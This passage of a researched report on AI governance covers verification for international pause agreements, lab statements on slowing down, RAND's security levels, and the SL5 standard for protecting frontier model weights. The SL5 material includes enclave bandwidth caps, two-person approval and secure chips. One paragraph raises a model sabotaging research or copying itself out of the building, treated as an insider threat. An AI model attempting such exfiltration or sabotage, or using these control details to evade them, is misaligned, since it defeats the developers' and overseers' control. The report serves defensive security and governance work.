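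| FlexHEGs that monitor a chip's work | 2–5 years | Medium |

"High" means they knew of no major technical obstacle. "Medium" means the method needed some innovation, which fewer than 200 experts could probably manage in a year. They had low confidence in most of these numbers. They also assumed that governments around the world would act as forcefully as the United States did after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Without that effort, the estimates are of little use for predicting when the methods will be ready. More than a year later, MIRI still listed secure chips and trusted data centres as targets for research.

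The table also shows that cameras and inspectors can do some of what secure chips would do, but governments would have to let foreigners into very sensitive buildings. Keeping AI data centres away from military bases would make this easier to accept.

Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that none of the methods is likely to withstand AI far more intelligent than people. An agreement meant to prevent such systems would have to be working before anyone built one.

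After its work on methods, the Technical Governance Team published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs and ban some AI research. Its authors, who do not include Thiergart, acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty doesn't yet exist.

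### Would anyone agree to slow down?

A country that slows down alone may fall behind one that doesn't. Good verification would reduce the fear of falling behind, and Scher and Thiergart hope it could make an agreement more likely, as it has in arms control. But it can't make a government sign if that government thinks it is winning or thinks the danger is small. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that an agreement might not be needed, at least in the short term, if export controls and strong security kept frontier AI within the United States, because domestic law could then control it.

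Critics of a halt also warn that stopping frontier development would delay its benefits, and that the monitoring could give a few governments great power over an important technology. Scher and Thiergart favour gathering chips in fewer places, which would make checks easier but might add to the worry about power. They reply that many people can still use chips kept in one building, as they do with cloud computing. This addresses the concern about access better than the concern about who could switch the chips off.

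AI companies have become more open to slowing down together. Anthropic said in 2026 that it expected to slow or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same (Felstead, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, 2026). In July, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed an open letter about slowing down, and said competition was too intense for any one company to do so alone (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the companies wanted neutral, government-backed rules and a way to verify that everyone was following them. OpenAI responded that the world may at some point need to pace AI development, and said it hoped to help the US government and others develop the tools to do so (quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

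While the tools don't exist, companies can make these statements without having to act on them, so the statements are weak evidence of what a company would do once a pause became possible. Felstead argues that a court might also treat a joint pause as an illegal agreement between competitors to restrict output. The features that would make a pause work, such as firm commitments, verification and penalties for violations, would also help prove that such an agreement existed. Companies would largely avoid this legal risk if Congress required them to stop when their models crossed set danger thresholds, but Felstead saw no sign in June 2026 that such a law was close.

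## What would protect frontier AI from the most capable states?

An AI company would have to keep its most valuable models in guarded, shielded buildings with no link to the internet. It would also need chips that keep data secret even from the computers around them, and staff vetted almost as strictly as for a government security clearance. Thiergart's organisation has published a first standard for this kind of protection and is working on prototypes. But current chips lack some of the protections the standard requires, and private companies may not be able to vet people well enough without a government's help.

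### The five security levels

The levels come from *Securing AI Model Weights*, for which RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. The report concentrates on weights because a thief who steals them avoids the cost of training. Training GPT-4 reportedly took $78 million of compute, while running such a model was estimated to cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. Weights are also easier to defend than most secrets. They fill terabytes, which makes copying them easier to notice, and most uses of a model don't require anyone to read the weights directly.

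Each level corresponds to the attackers it should stop:

| Level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for opportunities |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs and insiders |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

Levels 4 and 5 both involve states, but on very different scales. At level 4, the assumed attacker is a team of about 100 people who spend a year and up to $10 million on one target. At level 5, it is about 1,000 people with skills years ahead of anything public, who spend several years and up to $1 billion, and can use access their state has built up over decades. A company that is safe from a state's routine spying could therefore still lose its weights if that state made them a priority. In her 2025 talk, Thiergart said that level 5, unlike the lower levels, would need industry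 and government to work together.

AI companies don't publish their level. In that talk, Thiergart estimated that most frontier companies were finishing level 2 and moving into level 3, that a few might have some level 4 measures, and that some were much further behind.

The levels classify attackers by their people and money, but AI is changing how much a given number of people can do. In the same talk, she said someone had just used OpenAI's o3 model to find a previously unknown flaw in Linux, which she called a milestone. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, Anthropic's Mythos has since completed every task in CyBench, a widely used test of hacking skill. A small group with a good model may soon be able to do what RAND expected of a large group, so defences that were good enough for level 3 in 2024 may no longer be.

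### What the standard protects

RAND's 2024 report covers only the theft of weights. The SL5 standard also covers research and software that would help someone build a similar model, the data that goes into a model, and its outputs. It is meant to prevent tampering and disruption as well as theft.

Thiergart argues for including sabotage because, if China catches up with American AI, it would have more reason to sabotage American models, even if it had less reason to steal them. Once AI systems do most AI research, progress might become so fast that a developer who lost a few weeks could never catch up. Unlike the case for preventing theft, this argument depends on a forecast of very rapid acceleration, which she acknowledged is uncertain.

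The standard is mainly for companies close to automating their own AI research. Thiergart and colleagues expect such a company to gain more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it. This matters because the SL5 network has no outside connections, so customers couldn't reach a model inside it over the internet. RAND had assumed companies would need to keep their models available online.

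A model might also try to sabotage research or copy itself out of the building. Thiergart and colleagues treat this as a new kind of insider threat. They expect many of the same defences to help, but this version has no measures specifically for it. Thiergart doesn't think any system could contain a superintelligence indefinitely.

### How the standard works

The SL5 standard builds on NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Many of these controls leave details for each organisation to fill in. One, for example, requires entrances with two sets of interlocking doors at locations the organisation chooses. The SL5 standard keeps this control and specifies every entrance and exit of the protected area. Companies that already follow NIST can then see exactly what they would have to add.

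Thiergart and colleagues list 43 controls in 10 families. They chose controls that take years to prepare, since a company can't put up a shielded building or redesign a chip at short notice. Meeting all 43 would not be enough to reach level 5, because a later version of the list will add more ordinary controls, building on the US Defense Department's rules for cloud systems that hold secret information.

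One of the most important controls limits how much data can leave the machines that hold the weights. Those machines sit in a "weight enclave", a separate network inside the protected one, and hardware at its edge enforces the limit. Suppose the weights fill 2 terabytes, and 10,000 copies of the model each write 50 tokens a second at four bytes per token. Together they produce 2 megabytes of text a second. A cap high enough to let all that text out would also let the weights out in about 12 days. If only a hundredth of the text had to leave, the company could set the cap at 20 kilobytes a second, and stealing the weights would take more than three years.

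Thiergart and colleagues therefore suggest keeping the model's intermediate reasoning inside the enclave and sending out only the results. They haven't yet settled on figures for the cap. The cap works even when nobody notices the theft, but it does little to protect an algorithm that fits in a few lines of code.

Another control requires two people to approve sensitive operations on the weights, at least one of them from the highest of five staff grades. This prevents a spy or an employee under threat from acting alone. The paper describes this control as especially important because private companies can't investigate applicants as thoroughly as governments can. It also proposes a disclosure form modelled on the one for US security clearances, interviews for the top two grades, and repeat checks every 13 to 18 months.

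Connections between sites must pass through at least two encryption devices in a row, from different manufacturers. If one product has a flaw, or someone has tampered with it, the other should still protect the data. The paper lists as an open question whether even this would make a long-distance connection safe from a state.

The standard's hardest control to meet requires AI chips that can block the host, the ordinary computer they are attached to, from accessing their protected memory, whatever commands the host sends. An attacker who took over the host would then still be unable to read the weights.

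### Getting ready without switching over

Thiergart calls her strategy "optionality". A company would prepare the buildings, chips and staff now, carry on working much as usual, and switch to the full restrictions once its models became valuable or dangerous enough. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's work on the levels, recommends the same approach to the US government in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. Nevo argues that having the tools ready doesn't in itself slow AI down.

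A company can put off strict working rules until it needs them, but it has to pay for a secure building years earlier. Nevo estimates that full-scale secure data centres would cost tens of billions of dollars and thinks the government should own them.

The target dates vary between documents:

| Document | Option ready by | Time to switch over |
|---|---|---|
| Thiergart's talk, May 2025 | Within three years, "ideally shorter" | Not given |
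| IST staff biography | Not given | 1–3 months |
| IST project page | "In the coming years" | 3–6 months |
| SL5 standard, 2026 | 2028/2029 | Within 6 months |
| MATS call for fellows, 2026 | 2028 | Not given |

The group had grown to about 50 members when the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* was published online, and to 100 in its technical track alone when the standard appeared. If the documents appeared in that order, the target has become a little less ambitious. The one-to-three-month figure in the institute's biography is hard to place because the biography is undated.

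These differences could matter because OpenAI expects to have automated AI researchers by 2028, so an option that is ready in 2029 might come too late. If switching takes six months, a company has to see the danger six months ahead, and it can't get back anything stolen in the meantime. According to the task force's project page, level 5 will probably not arrive before automated AI research unless something changes.

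### What exists so far

So far, the group has mostly produced documents. It has written a preliminary draft of the standard and a separate framework for the five staff grades. It is also working on mock data centres, with the prototype planned for 2026, according to MATS. Its remaining work includes hardware components, guidance for applying the standard and ways to test defences at this level.

The people acknowledged for helping with the standard include OpenAI's chief information security officer, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer and a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency. Their help suggests that people who do this work consider the problem real, but according to the acknowledgements it doesn't imply endorsement, and it doesn't commit their employers to anything.

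In April 2025, Thiergart, writing as a grant-maker in *lisathiergart's Shortform*, offered to fund "impactful and neglected work" in two areas. The first was AI security, especially research on reaching level 5, prototypes of its components and secure hardware. The second was technical AI governance, including compute governance, export controls and FlexHEGs. Much of this overlaps with her own projects, so her list is weak evidence of what the field as a whole neglects.

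It may also be weak evidence of where money went. Her budget came from Manifund, a platform that gives experts money to pass on to projects. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists 146 grants for the 2025 cycle, and none is under her name. None of the project titles mentions hardware or data centres, which fits her view that such work is neglected, at least on that platform.

### Cost and slower research

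Level 5 would make everyday research harder. Researchers couldn't write and run code interactively inside a weight enclave, because every program would first have to pass tests and receive a digital signature. That includes programs for studying a model's internals, such as those used for activation addition. Each enclave must also fit in one facility, and enclaves can't be linked by network, so staff would have to move large amounts of data on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues concede that these restrictions might make it impossible to train one model across several sites.

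Their answer is to reserve the strictest rules for the enclaves. Elsewhere on the protected network, AI systems could still try out experimental code on isolated machines. In her talk, Thiergart also argued against simply copying government practice. Clearances take too long, many key engineers aren't US citizens, and few would move to a data centre in the desert. She thought dividing up information as strictly as US intelligence programmes do would reduce productivity too much.

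This last point is hard to reconcile with RAND's later work on protecting algorithms. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, make dividing up information the central principle, because an employee can give away an important idea in a short conversation. They expect the top two levels of protection to require isolated facilities and limits on remote work, travel and communication. Companies may be able to protect their weights without giving up open discussion among researchers, but they would probably have to limit it to protect their best ideas.

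### Weak incentives and missing chips

A company also has little reason to be the first to spend heavily on security. Nevo points out that it would bear only part of the harm from an attack. For instance, if a foreign state planted a hidden flaw for use in a future war, the company's profits wouldn't suffer in peacetime. The spending would also put it at a disadvantage against rivals that spent less.

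The companies' published plans supported this in 2025. According to Nevo, Google DeepMind planned only level 2 security for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. OpenAI had made no concrete security commitments for models that made biological or chemical terrorism much more likely.

Thiergart suggested rewarding companies that reach level 4 or 5 with cheaper power or exemptions from building regulations. These rewards might persuade a company to prepare, but they are less likely to persuade it to switch over, because that could mean withdrawing its best model from customers while its rivals kept selling theirs. A legal requirement on all companies would deal with that problem better.

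Even a willing company would struggle to buy the right chips. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, memory protection still depends on the host's processor, and makers of commercial chips don't promise that their chips will withstand physical attacks. Chip companies need years to add such protections, so buyers have to ask for them before the design is final. Thiergart and colleagues see promise in a 2024 research design that doesn't rely on the host. They also suggest allowing only bundles of operations that experts have checked for leaks. This approach wouldn't need the chipmaker's help but would be more complicated to run. They say it is an open question whether suitable chips will be available in time.

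### Secrecy and outside scrutiny

A building that keeps out spies can also keep out inspectors, independent researchers and anyone else who might find a problem. Under the standard, the company's own security chief or site manager certifies that the building is secure, even if the company is under pressure to switch over quickly. Thiergart and colleagues question how much assurance this certification gives compared with government approval.

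People without the top staff grade can enter with a constant escort and a log of everything they do. The standard doesn't limit this to employees, so it leaves room for outside visitors. The chips must also be able to prove to someone outside the building what software they are running. Inspectors could use that to check compliance with an agreement, though a company might still refuse to let them in.

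Nevo wants US agencies to stage realistic attacks on important AI systems every three months, and Thiergart has also called for tests by the intelligence services. These tests would be much harder to pass than self-certification. But the results would probably be secret, so the public would have to trust the government instead of the companies.
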